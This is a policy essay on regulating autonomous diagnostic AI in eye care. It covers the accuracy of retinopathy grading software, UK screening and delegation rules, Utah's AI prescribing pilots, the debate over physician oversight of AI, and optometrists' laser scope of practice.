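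The photographs came from every screening visit to the North East London programme in 2021 and 2022 that produced images. There were 202,886 visits by 126,365 people, and 201,438 of the visits had complete grading data. About 39% were by South Asian patients, 32% by White patients and 17% by Black patients. None of the companies had trained its software on these images or could see the human grades.

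The reference standard was the programme's own final grade for the patient's worse eye. Up to three people had graded each set of photographs. A second grader saw every set in which the first had found retinopathy, but only a tenth of those in which the first had found none. The reference grade for most healthy-looking eyes was therefore one person's opinion, and any disease that the software detected but this person had missed was counted as a false alarm. This standard favours human graders and is weaker than the one in IDx-DR's trial, though the sample is more than 200 times as large.

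The main measure was how many cases of referable retinopathy each system flagged. "Referable" covers the two advanced stages of the disease and any damage at the macula, the centre of the retina. Patients with only mild retinopathy elsewhere in the eye return for their next screening.

All eight systems were good at finding advanced disease. They flagged 96.7% to 99.8% of pre-proliferative cases, in which damage to the blood vessels is widespread, and 95.8% to 99.5% of proliferative cases, in which fragile new vessels have grown. Detection varied much more for patients with mild retinopathy and macular damage, from 79.5% to 98.3%. These patients made up about three quarters of all referable cases, so their results largely determined each system's overall score.

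False alarms varied even more. MONA flagged 4.3% of the patients with no visible retinopathy, and NEC's system flagged 61.4%.

Rudnicka and colleagues conclude that all eight systems matched or beat the first human graders on advanced disease, but this depends on which figure they use for the graders. Those graders called 95.8% of proliferative cases referable, and no system scored lower. But the software got credit for detecting any retinopathy in these patients, and by that measure the graders caught 98.4%. Only EyeArt, NEC and DRISTi did better. The second comparison is fairer because the English programme sends a patient's photographs to a second grader if the first finds any retinopathy, even if the first underestimates its severity.

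### What the percentages mean for 10,000 people

About 12.2% of the London visits involved referable retinopathy. Among 10,000 similar patients, 1,215 would have it, 8,506 would not, and the other 279 would have photographs too poor for human graders to use. The table leaves out those 279 and applies each system's measured rates to the rest.

| System | Sensitivity | Share of non-referable patients flagged | Cases caught | Cases missed | Flagged without referable disease |
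|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NEC | 98.7% | 69.5% | 1,199 | 16 | 5,912 |
| EyeArt | 98.2% | 39.8% | 1,193 | 22 | 3,385 |
| EyeCheckup | 95.8% | 60.1% | 1,164 | 51 | 5,112 |
| OphtAI | 89.8% | 25.5% | 1,091 | 124 | 2,169 |
| DRISTi | 87.2% | 44.0% | 1,059 | 156 | 3,743 |
| Remidio | 87.0% | 19.1% | 1,057 | 158 | 1,625 |
| MONA | 84.2% | 13.5% | 1,023 | 192 | 1,148 |
| Retmarker | 83.7% | 24.6% | 1,017 | 198 | 2,092 |

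EyeArt would miss 170 fewer cases than MONA but flag about 2,200 more people who don't have referable disease. About 186 of MONA's 192 missed cases would be mild retinopathy with macular damage, some of which needs no treatment yet. About three would be pre-proliferative and three proliferative. The people with proliferative retinopathy would be in real danger of losing their sight, and their next screening might be one or two years away.

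The burden of false alarms depends on who reviews the flagged patients. The London researchers intended the photographs to go to a human grader, who would spend a few minutes on them and usually send the patient home. Many of these patients do have mild retinopathy, so there was something for the software to detect. If a clinic instead referred every flagged patient straight to a specialist, EyeArt's settings in this study would produce almost three needless appointments for every useful one.

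England already requires human graders to have a sensitivity above 85% and a specificity above 80% for referable retinopathy. Of these eight systems, only Remidio would meet both requirements. NEC and EyeArt, which missed the fewest cases, would fail on specificity. A standard designed for people is therefore a poor way to choose software for this job, where a missed case does more harm than a false alarm. Companies can also change the balance between sensitivity and specificity. Six of the eight systems had a second setting for finding more severe disease, which raised fewer false alarms but caught fewer referable cases.

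A simple eye chart would help too. Counting everyone with poor vision as flagged raised the range of sensitivities from 84–99% to 87–99%, and only modestly increased the number of patients for humans to check.

### Differences between groups of patients

Earlier researchers were concerned that software trained mostly on White patients might do worse on others, since the colour of the retina varies between ethnic groups. Rudnicka and colleagues found little sign of this for advanced disease, where each system's sensitivity typically varied by less than two percentage points between groups.

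The differences were larger for referable retinopathy as a whole. DRISTi caught 91.0% of cases among White patients but 83.9% among Black patients, and Retmarker had a similar gap. EyeArt's sensitivity was almost the same for every ethnic group, but it wrongly flagged 48.1% of Black patients without referable disease, compared with 35.8% of White patients. These false positives mean extra work for graders in England, but in a system of direct referral they would send Black patients on unnecessary trips more often than White patients.

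Age mattered more than ethnicity. MONA's sensitivity fell from 90.2% in people under 30 to 76.2% in those aged 75 or over. Cataracts and small pupils, which make photographs worse, probably explain much of the decline, and human graders also missed more disease in older patients. A population-wide average can hide a weakness like this, so a clinic that serves mostly older people would need to check the figures for that age group before buying.

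### Scotland's old grader and England's caution

*Generating evidence to support the role of AI in diabetic eye screening* (Macdonald, Zhelev and colleagues, 2025) reports that Scotland has used software to grade retinal photographs since 2011. The program, iGradingM, follows rules that people wrote, while newer systems learn patterns from example photographs. iGradingM checks the images first and sends human graders those that seem to show retinopathy or are too poor to read. No human grades the images of patients it clears, so for them it acts autonomously.

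iGradingM isn't especially accurate. The UK National Screening Committee's *Automated grading in the Diabetic Eye Screening Programme* (2026), an evidence review that the committee uses to advise ministers on screening, cites a 2024 study by Fleming and colleagues in which iGradingM was less sensitive than human graders for retinopathy of any severity. Some newer systems have matched human sensitivity, yet England, Wales and Northern Ireland use no automated grading. Accuracy alone is therefore unlikely to explain why iGradingM is in routine use and the newer systems are not.

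In 2024 the committee received a proposal for software to replace the person who grades each photograph first in England. People would still check flagged photographs and a tenth of the rest. The March 2026 review judged the proposal on three criteria.

Some systems met the accuracy criteria. The review singled out EyeArt, NEC and EyeCheckup, whose sensitivity for referable retinopathy was comparable to that of human graders across ethnic and age groups. It based this on the London study. Because the review assessed fairness by sensitivity alone, it didn't count EyeArt's extra false alarms among Black patients against the system.

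Reviewers found four studies from Spain and the US on the software's wider clinical effects, which compared clinics before and after they introduced it. All four had serious flaws, and none measured whether fewer people lost their sight. There were no British studies of cost from 2020 onwards. Rudnicka and colleagues cite their own earlier estimate that software could save the NHS £8–10 million a year, but that estimate was based on older versions of the programs.

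Accuracy figures for software alone can't fill these gaps, because the software would be one step in a longer process. Macdonald and colleagues point out that a second grader who knows the program has flagged a patient may be more inclined to see disease, an effect called anchoring. Hospitals would then receive more unnecessary referrals, even though a person had checked each one. A grader who sees hundreds of false alarms might also start to dismiss the program's flags too quickly. No study in the review had replaced the first grader with software, kept the later human graders, and compared the final grades with those from the all-human process.

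Software can also have benefits that accuracy doesn't measure. LSHTM's *AI screening helps more people with diabetes access sight-saving eye care* (2026) reports that people who received AI-supported screening were almost twice as likely as a comparison group to attend specialist follow-up. A slightly less accurate program could save more sight than a more accurate one if more of its patients attended follow-up.

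The reviewers recommended trying the best systems in the NHS under observation. Screening centres would measure the software's errors, its effect on the graders who come after it, and the cost. At first, they could also have people check more than the usual tenth of cleared patients, in case the software misses serious disease. The trial would serve much the same purpose as the supervised practice a trainee optometrist does after showing that she knows the material.

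In May, the UK National Screening Committee's *UK NSC consults on use of artificial intelligence* (2026) invited comments on the review and confirmed that the committee did not currently recommend automated grading. The consultation closed on 3 August. As of early December, the committee does not appear to have published a new recommendation, so its position seems to stand.

### Could software sit the optometrist's examinations?

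IDx-DR only detects diabetic retinopathy, so it could not take an optometry examination. A general language model could take one, and some proposals for licensing clinical AI would require such a model to pass examinations like those that clinicians take. The idea is attractive because nobody can run a large study for every disease a general model might be asked about. An examination would instead test a sample of the model's abilities, as it does for a person.

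Such models have done well on clinicians' tests for some time. *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology* (Thirunavukarasu et al., 2024) reports that GPT-4 correctly answered 69% of 87 text questions from a mock British specialist examination. The median scores were 76% for expert ophthalmologists, 59% for trainees and 43% for junior doctors. The study excluded questions that relied on images, which is a large omission in eye care.

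Practical examinations are harder than written ones to pass by recalling facts. *Towards conversational diagnostic artificial intelligence* (Tu et al., 2025) compared Google's AMIE system with primary care physicians in text consultations with actors playing patients. Specialists rated AMIE's consultations higher on 30 of 32 measures, including diagnostic accuracy. This is good evidence that a model can take a medical history and not just answer questions about one. However, the physicians weren't used to consulting by text, and neither they nor AMIE had to physically examine a patient.

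Passing an exam may still be weaker evidence of competence for software than for a person. *Fidelity of Medical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Bedi et al., 2025) replaced the correct option in multiple-choice questions with "none of the other answers". A candidate who understood the medicine would find the new version a little harder. All six models scored lower, by about 9 percentage points for the best and 38 for the worst. The weaker models had apparently relied on familiar question-and-answer patterns, which a model can learn from the many practice questions online.

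Ordinary users can also lose much of the benefit of a model's knowledge. Bean and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Given the descriptions directly, the models named a relevant condition about 95% of the time. People who consulted the same models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, no better than a group who used whatever method they liked. Some left out important details, and others didn't follow good suggestions. Most examination questions supply all the relevant facts, so they can't reveal this problem.

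Newer models have since replaced those in all four studies and would probably score higher on every test. Even so, a board could infer less from software's high score than from a person's. An optometrist who can manage a rare inflammation of the eye can almost certainly tell a left eye from a right one in a photograph. Software that does the first well can still be unreliable at the second, and examiners have no long record of which of its abilities go together. A company can also update a model overnight, so the version in use may not be the one that passed.

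Software can be tested far more thoroughly than any optometrist. An examiner can give it 200,000 cases and repeat the test after every update, and each copy of the same version should perform much the same under the same conditions. Proposals for an ordinary pass mark would waste this advantage. A regulator could use clinicians' examinations as an easy way to reject weak models, then test the rest on unpublished patient records for each task they would perform alone. For a 55-year-old woman with diabetes, a model's miss rate among people her age, photographed with the camera in her clinic, would be a much better guide to its safety than a pass in general optometry.

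## Referral and supervision when a case exceeds the permitted task

Some patients will have a problem that a diagnostic program wasn't built for, however well the company tests it. Optometrists face this every day, and the law lets them refer patients whose problems they can't handle and supervise people to whom they delegate part of their work.

### The duty to refer

Under the General Optical Council's *Rules relating to Injury or Disease of the Eye* (1999), a UK optometrist or dispensing optician must by default refer a patient to a doctor when it "appears to" them that the patient has an injury or disease of the eye. The rules define injury or disease as any anatomical, pathological or physiological abnormality, so an optometrist doesn't need to know what the disease is before referring the patient.

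An optometrist who suspects disease must tell the patient to see a doctor. Where practicable, she must also send a written report of her findings and the reasons for her suspicion to a doctor the patient names. If the case looks urgent, she must do what she can to alert a doctor immediately. The College of Optometrists advises her to keep a copy of the referral letter and a note of what she told the patient. If the patient refuses to see a doctor, she must record the refusal and the reasons for it.

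Since 2005, optometrists have also been able to refer patients to non-doctors with the expertise to treat the condition, or to a service that organises referrals. A dispensing optician may refer a patient to an optometrist.

An optometrist may decide not to refer a patient if she judges referral unjustified, impractical or inadvisable. For example, she might reasonably monitor a small, flat freckle at the back of the eye that hasn't changed in years. If she doesn't refer, she must record a description of the abnormality, her reason for not referring and any advice or treatment she gave. If appropriate, and if the patient agrees, she must also inform the patient's GP.

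Under one clause, an optometrist who is testing a patient's sight or fitting lenses on a doctor's instructions doesn't have to refer the patient back, but she must promptly report any eye disease of which the doctor "may be unaware". For example, if a doctor sends her a patient with a misshapen cornea for contact lenses and she notices a swollen optic nerve, she must tell the doctor.

In the US, the duty to refer varies by state. Now that optometrists can diagnose and treat many diseases, the limits on treatment often determine when they must refer, as with iridotomies in Kansas. Some states also discipline optometrists for failing to refer. Under California's Business and Professions Code, for example, it is unprofessional conduct not to refer a patient when an examination shows a substantial likelihood of disease that needs a physician's attention. This duty is narrower than the British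 one, which covers any abnormality. American optometrists can usually keep patients whose diseases their state lets them treat, as long as they meet the standard of care.

In both countries, the duty works because optometrists' training covers far more than their scope of practice, so they can recognise diseases that they may not treat. A New Hampshire optometrist who may not use a laser to treat a clouded lens capsule can still recognise one. The British trigger for referral would be weak by itself, because an optometrist who never looked inside the eye would find nothing to refer. The *Opticians Act 1989* prevents this by requiring optometrists to look for disease whenever they test sight.

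### A tumour in the same photograph

Suppose the 55-year-old woman with diabetes goes to her family doctor instead of an optometrist, and the staff photograph her retinas and run IDx-DR. The photographs are sharp and show no more than mild retinopathy. But the optic disc in one eye has the deep hollow typical of glaucoma, and the other eye has a dark, raised patch that is a melanoma, a cancer that can spread and kill her.

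The program reports that it has not detected more than mild diabetic retinopathy, and the clinic tells the patient to come back in a year. By the standards of IDx-DR's trial, this result is correct and would count towards the program's specificity.

A British optometrist who saw the same photographs would have to act on both findings. She would probably phone an eye hospital that day about the dark patch and write a referral letter about the optic disc. She could refer the patient even though she couldn't treat either disease and might not be sure that the patch was a melanoma.

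If IDx-DR had found more than mild retinopathy, the woman would have gone to an eye-care professional, who would probably have seen the melanoma too. If the photographs had been too blurred for the program to analyse, the clinic might well have sent her for an eye examination. Patients with clear photographs and fairly healthy blood vessels are therefore most at risk from this gap, even though their results are the most reassuring.

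Melanomas of the eye are very rare, so software that ignores them could still do far more good than harm. Glaucoma is a bigger worry because it is much more common, especially among people with diabetes. The harm also depends on what patients would have done without the software. A patient who cancels her annual visit to the optometrist because of a negative result could lose some of her sight to undetected glaucoma, while one who would never have had her eyes examined is no worse off.

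The British duty to refer applies to disease that "appears" to the optometrist. Extending it to software wouldn't make a program that detects only retinopathy refer patients for other diseases, because the program has no output for them. A legislature would also have to specify which other diseases the program must look for, and somebody would have to test its accuracy on each.

A regulator could instead require someone with suitable training to check the photographs for other diseases within, say, two weeks. That would bring back much of the cost that autonomous software is supposed to save. A cheaper rule would require telling patients, in their written results, that nobody has checked them for glaucoma or other eye diseases. IDx-DR's label already warns that the program doesn't screen for glaucoma, but patients don't usually read the labels of devices their doctors use.

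### Would broader models find it?

Companies could also build software that looks for more diseases. Since at least 2017, researchers have been testing programs that search retinal photographs for glaucoma and macular degeneration as well as diabetic retinopathy.

Each extra disease a program checks for adds false alarms. If it checks for ten diseases and wrongly flags 5% of healthy people for each, about 40% of healthy people will get at least one false alarm, assuming the errors are independent. It would need very high specificity for each disease, or a cheap human check on the people it flags.

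General models aren't limited to a fixed list of diseases, and the evidence on how well they diagnose is now strong. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarises several of the studies. In one, OpenAI's o3 model ranked the correct diagnosis first in 60% of 377 complex real cases, while a group of 20 physicians did so in 15.9% of a subset of 302. But each case had a diagnosis, and the only task was to find it. To learn whether a model would catch the woman's melanoma, researchers would have to give it thousands of ordinary retinal photographs, ask only about retinopathy, and count both the tumours it correctly reported and its false alarms.

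The study comparing Google's AMIE system with physicians comes closer to this because it also covered the review of symptoms across the body, which can bring out problems the patient hasn't mentioned. The judges rated AMIE favourably on this review in 88% of cases and the physicians in 35%. Software doesn't get tired or run late, so a broad model might look for unexpected problems more thoroughly than a busy clinician. Still, asking an actor about symptoms is quite different from spotting a lesion in a photograph.

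Broader models will probably narrow the gap, then, but device law could hinder this. If a company's indications cover only diabetic retinopathy, a program that also reports a possible melanoma goes beyond its permitted task. Regulators could authorise the program to refer patients for findings it may not diagnose. It could diagnose retinopathy on its own, but for anything else it could only tell the patient to have her eyes examined soon. Early American optometry acts similarly allowed optometrists to detect a disease but required a physician to confirm it. The company would still have to show that these extra referrals didn't overwhelm clinics with healthy people.

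### What a British optometrist may delegate

Delegation means giving part of a professional task to someone else while keeping responsibility for it. The General Optical Council (2026) consulted on delegation in the sight test from 15 July to 21 October. Its 2013 statement ruled out delegation to dispensing opticians but didn't mention optical assistants, who may have no professional qualification. In research the Council commissioned in 2023, 11 of 15 participants had support staff doing tests such as eye-pressure checks and retinal photographs, according to the papers for the Council's *Second meeting in 2026 of the Council held in PUBLIC* (2026).

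The draft statement in those papers would let an optometrist delegate eye-pressure checks, side-vision tests, automatic refraction, and retinal photographs or scans to anyone with suitable training, as long as the optometrist stayed in overall control. The optometrist couldn't delegate subjective refraction. The Council, citing its 2023 decision on dispensing opticians, said it was not satisfied that delegating this would be safe, and it didn't ask for views on the question. The dispensing opticians' association wants the Council to reconsider because technology has improved.

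All the tasks on the Council's list involve collecting information, and none involves interpreting it. The Association of Optometrists (AOP) supports this division. It accepts that the NHS sight test in England might have collapsed without assistants, but insists that the optometrist must interpret the results and decide when to repeat a test.

Autonomous retinal software would take over the part of the work that the AOP wants optometrists to keep. The Council's draft leaves the choice of technology to the optometrist, so it doesn't forbid this. She would have to satisfy herself that the program was safe and accurate, and she would remain responsible for the patient. If the program missed the woman's melanoma during a sight test, the optometrist couldn't excuse herself by pointing out that it only screened for retinopathy.

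The draft also distinguishes delegation from assistance. A technician who photographs a patient's retinas before the optometrist sees the patient is doing a delegated task. A technician who operates a microscope while an optometrist watches the live image and makes every judgement is only assisting, even if the optometrist is in another city.

A court might reject the Council's reading of the law. One organisation has told the Council that it interprets the legislation differently and is willing to go to court. The Council cites a 2026 Court of Appeal judgment in a case involving the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys. The judgment distinguished the tasks of litigation from "carrying on" litigation, which is done by the person who directs, controls and takes responsibility for those tasks. If the courts treated sight tests the same way, an optometrist in control of a test would be the person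 testing sight even if technicians and software did parts of it. But the Opticians Act is worded differently, so the judgment is only an analogy.

### Supervision from another building

Under the Council's current standards, an optometrist who delegates a task must be on the premises and ready to intervene. Some companies are trialling teleoptometry, in which the patient visits a practice where a technician operates the equipment and the optometrist appears on a screen. The consultation offered two ways to change the rule, without favouring either.

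| | Option 1 | Option 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Optometrist who delegates the task | May oversee it remotely | May oversee it remotely |
| Who must be on the premises | Another optometrist or a dispensing optician, qualified for the delegated task | No registered professional |
| If something goes wrong | The person on site can step in | The remote optometrist intervenes from a distance or sends the patient elsewhere |

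If a technician gets a surprisingly high reading of a patient's eye pressure, under option 1 a qualified person in the building could measure it again. Under option 2, the remote optometrist could ask the technician to repeat the test, but if she still didn't trust the result, she would have to send the patient to another practice or a hospital. The AOP thinks this would put more pressure on hospitals when the NHS wants high-street optometrists to relieve it.

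The evidence on splitting up the test is limited. In research for the Council, Jonuscheit and colleagues asked a panel of experts about carrying out parts of it at different times, in different places or by different people. The panel broadly agreed that this was risky for patients such as those over 50 with risk factors for eye disease, but couldn't agree on whether it was risky for young adults with no symptoms or risk factors. The draft would therefore require businesses to have a written procedure for identifying unsuitable patients, and another for when a patient's unsuitability only becomes clear during the appointment. Together, these work much like a device's indications for use combined with a duty to refer. The woman with diabetes would probably need to see an optometrist in person.

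The AOP calls much of the research behind the proposals flawed. Some of the studies compared remote care with no care at all during the Covid-19 pandemic, and others came from countries where patients are used to having their refraction and eye-health check in different places. The objection is a good one, because a service that is better than nothing may still be worse than an ordinary sight test. But in towns that can't recruit an optometrist, having no test nearby may be the realistic alternative. Kalwant Grewal, a member of the Council, argued that keeping the current rules could itself harm patients by reducing access, according to OT's *GOC to consult on proposed updated statement on the testing of sight* (2026). (OT is the AOP's own magazine.)

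The AOP sees problems with both options. Its clinical and policy director, Peter Hampson, says in OT's *AOP briefing unpacks GOC consultation on update to sight testing statement* (2026) that it is unclear how anyone could assure patients' safety without an optometrist on the premises. An optometrist on site, though, might have to run her own clinic while helping colleagues with a remote one, which Hampson thinks could put her under unacceptable pressure. On balance, the AOP wants an optometrist on site, with extra protections. It suggests making her an employee, because locums have fewer rights if they object to their workload.

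Its complaint about enforcement is harder to answer because the Council doesn't regulate every optical business, and several of the proposed safeguards, such as auditing a new type of sight test, would be the responsibility of the business. The draft acknowledges this and states that individual optometrists remain accountable wherever they work. The Council could then hold an employed optometrist accountable for a remote system that her employer chose and she had no power to change.

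The Council would not allow remote supervision of students under either option, reasoning that students have little clinical experience and may need help quickly in an emergency. New diagnostic software has no clinical record, so there is a similar case for supervising it closely at first and relaxing the rules later.

The Council hasn't announced a decision yet. According to its page for the *Consultation on (i) proposed updated testing of sight statement* (2026), it is analysing the responses until 31 March 2027. The June papers planned for the Council to vote on the final statement and standards in March 2027.

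### Utah's shrinking reviews

Utah is already supervising medical software in stages. In October 2026, Nolla Health began a one-year pilot in which an app prescribes treatments for mild to moderate acne. The patient scans her face and fills in a medical history. The app scores the severity of her acne and chooses from eight approved topical treatments.

TechSpot's *Utah will become first state to let AI examine patients* (2026) describes the stages:

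- Doctors review the first 100 prescriptions before the pharmacy gets them.
- For the next 400 patients, the app sends prescriptions straight to the pharmacy, and a physician reviews them each week.
- After that, a doctor reviews at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

Only the first of these stages can stop a bad prescription before it reaches the patient, and it is quite short. Even if the doctors found no mistakes in 100 prescriptions, the app's true error rate could plausibly be as high as 3%. If they found none in 500, that upper limit would fall to about 0.6%.

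The monthly review is better at finding repeated mistakes than isolated ones. If doctors check a random tenth of prescriptions, they have a 90% chance of missing a single mistake. If the app makes the same mistake with 22 patients, the doctors have a 90% chance of seeing it at least once, though some patients will have been using the wrong cream for weeks. This may be acceptable for mild treatments. Nolla's chief executive, Luis Wenus, says their side effects are limited to irritation or dryness where the patient applies them. The same review would be much too weak for software that decides whether someone has glaucoma, because damage to the optic nerve is permanent.

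Nolla's app could also face a version of the melanoma problem, because a scan of a patient's face might include a cancerous mole. A rule that requires an app to refer a patient to a doctor when its confidence is low is useful for borderline acne, but it wouldn't reliably catch the mole, because the app could assess the acne correctly and with high confidence without ever assessing the mole. Reviewing doctors might notice the mole if they saw the scan, but not if they saw only the app's score and prescription.

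Doctronic's prescription-renewal pilot has moved more slowly and was still in its first phase in November. According to Tanner, the medical licensing board objected to it on clinical as well as legal grounds, saying that a renewal requires a fresh assessment of the patient. Brian Anderson, who heads the Coalition for Health AI, told Tanner that a patient's latest blood results, for example, might be a reason to change the medicine or stop it.

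The board's objection is about cases that start within the permitted task and then exceed it. A routine renewal becomes a new treatment decision when the patient develops a side effect or starts taking another drug. Software could check for some signs that a case needs review, such as an overdue blood test, and refer those patients to a doctor. It would be more likely to miss a symptom the patient hasn't reported, but so would a doctor who renewed the prescription without speaking to her.

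Eleven organisations want medical boards across the US to oppose systems like Doctronic's until their safety and legality have been reviewed further. In a July letter to the Federation of State Medical Boards, published by Public Citizen (2026), they object to pilots that begin with a physician checking every case and then reduce the checks. They also complain that much of the published evidence comes from simulations and the companies' own studies.

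The State of Utah's undated slide presentation, *AI in Clinical Medicine*, lists "no framework for competency, scope, or oversight" and no standard way to report near misses among the gaps in regulation. It describes a working group that will review what each system may do and advise the medical board. The British regulator is consulting on its supervision rules before it relaxes them, while Utah is working out its rules as the pilots run. Utah will learn faster this way, provided that the reviewing doctors record their findings and someone outside the companies examines them.

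### Does a supervising doctor make things better?

Supervision assumes that a doctor who checks the software's work will improve it. Ezekiel Emanuel, who is also among those proposing a federal licence for clinical AI, and three co-authors challenged this assumption in a JAMA essay published on 14 August 2026. They argued that once AI is consistently better than physicians at a task, having a physician correct its errors "is likely to worsen rather than improve AI performance" (quoted in Medical Economics). They predict that autonomous AI could be ready for some clinical work, and perhaps much of it, by 2030.

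Their main evidence is a 2024 analysis that combined 106 experiments, at least 20 of them in medicine. When people were better than AI at a task, working together improved the results. When the AI was better, adding a person made its results significantly worse. They give two reasons for this. People, especially experts, often overrule advice from software even after hearing that it is more accurate. Physicians who rely on AI may also lose some of their skill, as researchers have found among doctors who perform colonoscopies with AI assistance.

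A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies has also been cited against physician supervision of AI, because teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone. This is weaker support than it seems, since it doesn't show that the teams did worse. If a physician's check neither helps nor harms patients on average, it wastes money but doesn't endanger them.

The comparisons between AI and physicians have weaknesses too. Most use simulated cases, though a 2023 randomised trial tested a voice-based AI that helped people with type 2 diabetes adjust their insulin. Patients using the AI reached their best dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days under standard care. In a study of Microsoft's diagnostic system, the AI was right about four times as often as the physicians, but the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. The paper acknowledges most of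 these limits, along with a few recent studies in which physicians matched or beat AI. Two of its authors, Neal Khosla and Vinod Khosla, have a financial interest in the conclusion. Neal runs the health company Curai, and Vinod has invested in Curai and OpenAI.

The American Medical Association and the American College of Physicians hold the opposite view. The Association prefers the term "augmented intelligence" to emphasise that AI should assist physicians, and the College says that AI should not supplant their decisions. These are general policies that don't respond to the essay or address its evidence that assistance can make results worse.

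The letter from the eleven organisations, which predates the essay by two weeks, makes a better argument for the other side. Public Citizen and the other signatories worry that physicians will overrule software too rarely. A physician under pressure to work quickly may approve whatever the software recommends, making her supervision nominal. The signatories want boards to require records of when clinicians intervene, override or reject the software's output.

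Emanuel and colleagues worry that doctors will interfere too much with the software, while the letter's signatories worry that they will interfere too little. Both can be right about different clinics. The records the signatories want would help settle the question, because researchers could follow up patients whose doctors overruled the software and check whether the doctors were right. If they were usually wrong on a particular task, that would be a good reason to stop doctors from overruling the software on that task.

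However, we can learn little from the experiments in the 2024 analysis about what happens outside the software's task. If IDx-DR detects retinopathy better than a family doctor does, letting the doctor overrule it on retinopathy will probably do harm. But IDx-DR can't detect melanoma at all, so even a mediocre human observer is better at that, and the same analysis suggests that a person should help there. Emanuel and colleagues also point to chess, where computers have played better alone than with human partners since 2017. In chess, though, everything relevant is on the board, whereas a patient may have a disease that the software can't detect.

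A clinic could let the software decide about retinopathy and have an optometrist check the photographs only for other diseases. She could add a referral but not cancel one. This would keep her from overruling correct positive results while patients still benefited from her wider training. It would also help preserve her skills. If she stopped reading retinal photographs because software was better at finding retinopathy, she might lose the ability to notice a melanoma after a few years.

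## How permitted tasks are widened, and on what evidence

In Utah's acne pilot, the app gains independence after a set number of cases. Optometrists cannot widen their scope of practice this way. To gain permission to use a laser, they usually have to persuade a state legislature, against organised opposition from ophthalmologists, and legislators have had little good evidence on which to base their decisions.

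### From a bill to a treated patient

Optometrists' associations promote the laser bills, and ophthalmologists organise against them. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's Surgical Scope Fund gives grants to state ophthalmology societies to make their case to legislators and the public. The fund's chair, Kenneth Cheng, urged physicians to build relationships with their legislators, according to Healio's 2019 article *Optometric integration and scope of practice still disputed*.

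That year Wyoming, which had 166 optometrists and 54 ophthalmologists, considered a bill to allow optometrists some surgery. Its sponsors thought optometrists were easier to reach in remote areas. The Senate passed it in January, but the House postponed it indefinitely in February. Cheng says it failed because ophthalmologists had shown legislators that access to optometrists was no better. Two years later Wyoming let optometrists use lasers. Optometrists can try again in the next session when a bill is defeated, and Cooper found no expansion between 1971 and 2011 that a legislature later reversed.

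After the governor signs the bill, the state board usually writes the training rules, which vary a good deal between states. The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review, which advises Utah's legislators on licensing, compared eight states in *Optometrist Laser Surgery Privileges* (2023). Four required a 32-hour course, with lectures and practical work, and at least one examination. The other four accepted proof of education from an accredited institution.

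An optometrist then has to take any required training, get access to a laser and arrange for insurers to pay her, and most don't. In 2022, 34 years after Oklahoma's optometry board first approved lasers, 17.9% of the Oklahoma optometrists in Medicare's data billed for capsulotomies on at least 11 patients. In Kentucky, 11 years after its law, the figure was 8.9%. These figures come from a paper by Kihwan Bae and Liam Sigaud of West Virginia University, which Sigaud presented to Maine's legislature in *Testimony on LD 1803*. Medicare's data leave out anyone who treated ten patients or fewer, so a few more optometrists may use a laser occasionally.

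### What each side argues, and what it earns

Optometrists argue that they have the training and that patients need them. The number of ophthalmologists per 100,000 people in the US fell from 6.30 in 1995 to 5.68 in 2017, while the number of optometrists rose from 11.06 in 1990 to 16.11 in 2017. A capsulotomy typically takes less than ten minutes in an office. The New Hampshire man with the clouded lens capsule has already seen someone who can diagnose it, and optometrists see little reason to send him elsewhere for the laser.

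Cheng replies that "no procedure is a minor procedure" and that anyone who operates needs medical school, an internship and a residency in ophthalmology. The stronger part of this argument is about judgement, since aiming the laser is a fairly small part of the job. The person using it must decide whether the capsule is causing the hazy sight, whether treatment can wait, and what to do if the pressure in the eye rises sharply or the retina detaches afterwards. An optometrist who performs a few capsulotomies a year may never have managed a serious complication.

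Richard Lindstrom, a Minnesota eye surgeon, says in Healio that after medical school and a one-year internship, his licence arguably allowed him to transplant organs. He trained for five more years before specialising in eye surgery, and his own surgery centre wouldn't let him repair a detached retina. "We police ourselves", he says. This helps the optometrists' case more than he intends, because if restraint and hospital rules can keep physicians within their competence, they could do the same for optometrists, as they already do in English eye departments.

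Both professions have money at stake. Medicare paid Oklahoma's optometrists an average of about $225 per capsulotomy in 2022, adjusted for local costs. Those who billed for at least 11 patients treated 39 on average, which comes to roughly $8,800 a year before the cost of the laser and without counting other insurers. That sum is modest for one practice, but optometrists who treat patients themselves also run less risk of losing them to another practice.

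Ophthalmologists could lose work to optometrists, especially independent ones who use lasers, but they also profit from employing optometrists who send them surgical patients. Lindstrom estimated in 2019 that two-thirds of ophthalmologists employed at least one optometrist. Cynthia Matossian, an ophthalmologist with five optometrists on her staff, said they had brought in more patients and so more surgery. Lindstrom's practice had 12, and he said it wouldn't let them perform invasive surgery even if Minnesota did.

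### Evidence on safety

The most worrying study for optometrists concerns trabeculoplasty, a laser treatment for glaucoma. *Comparison of Outcomes of Laser Trabeculoplasty Performed by Optometrists vs Ophthalmologists in Oklahoma* (Stein et al., 2016) examined Medicare claims for 1,384 eyes treated between 2008 and 2013. Of the eyes treated by optometrists, 35.9% later had another trabeculoplasty, compared with 15.1% of those treated by ophthalmologists. After adjusting for differences between the patients, the researchers estimated that an optometrist's patient was nearly three times as likely, at any given time, to have another session in the same eye.

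However, "need" may be the wrong word. The drainage tissue forms a ring around the iris, and a practitioner can treat half of it in one session and the other half some weeks later. If Oklahoma's optometrists did this more often than its ophthalmologists, many of their repeat sessions were the second half of a planned treatment. Medicare claims don't record why a second session took place.

Given this objection, the 35.9% should not be read as a failure rate. The study also didn't measure eye pressure after treatment, vision loss or complications. It shows that patients of the two professions had different courses of treatment, and even a planned second session means another trip and another bill for the patient. Researchers could settle the matter by checking medical records for how much of the ring each session covered.

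The Utah Office of Professional Licensure Review looked for harm more directly, by asking regulators in states that already allowed optometrists to use lasers. The regulators knew of at least 195,000 laser procedures by optometrists and had recorded one negative outcome, one disciplinary action and one confirmed malpractice case. (The report's cover is dated January 2023, but the Office used workforce data from September 2023, so January 2024 is more likely.)

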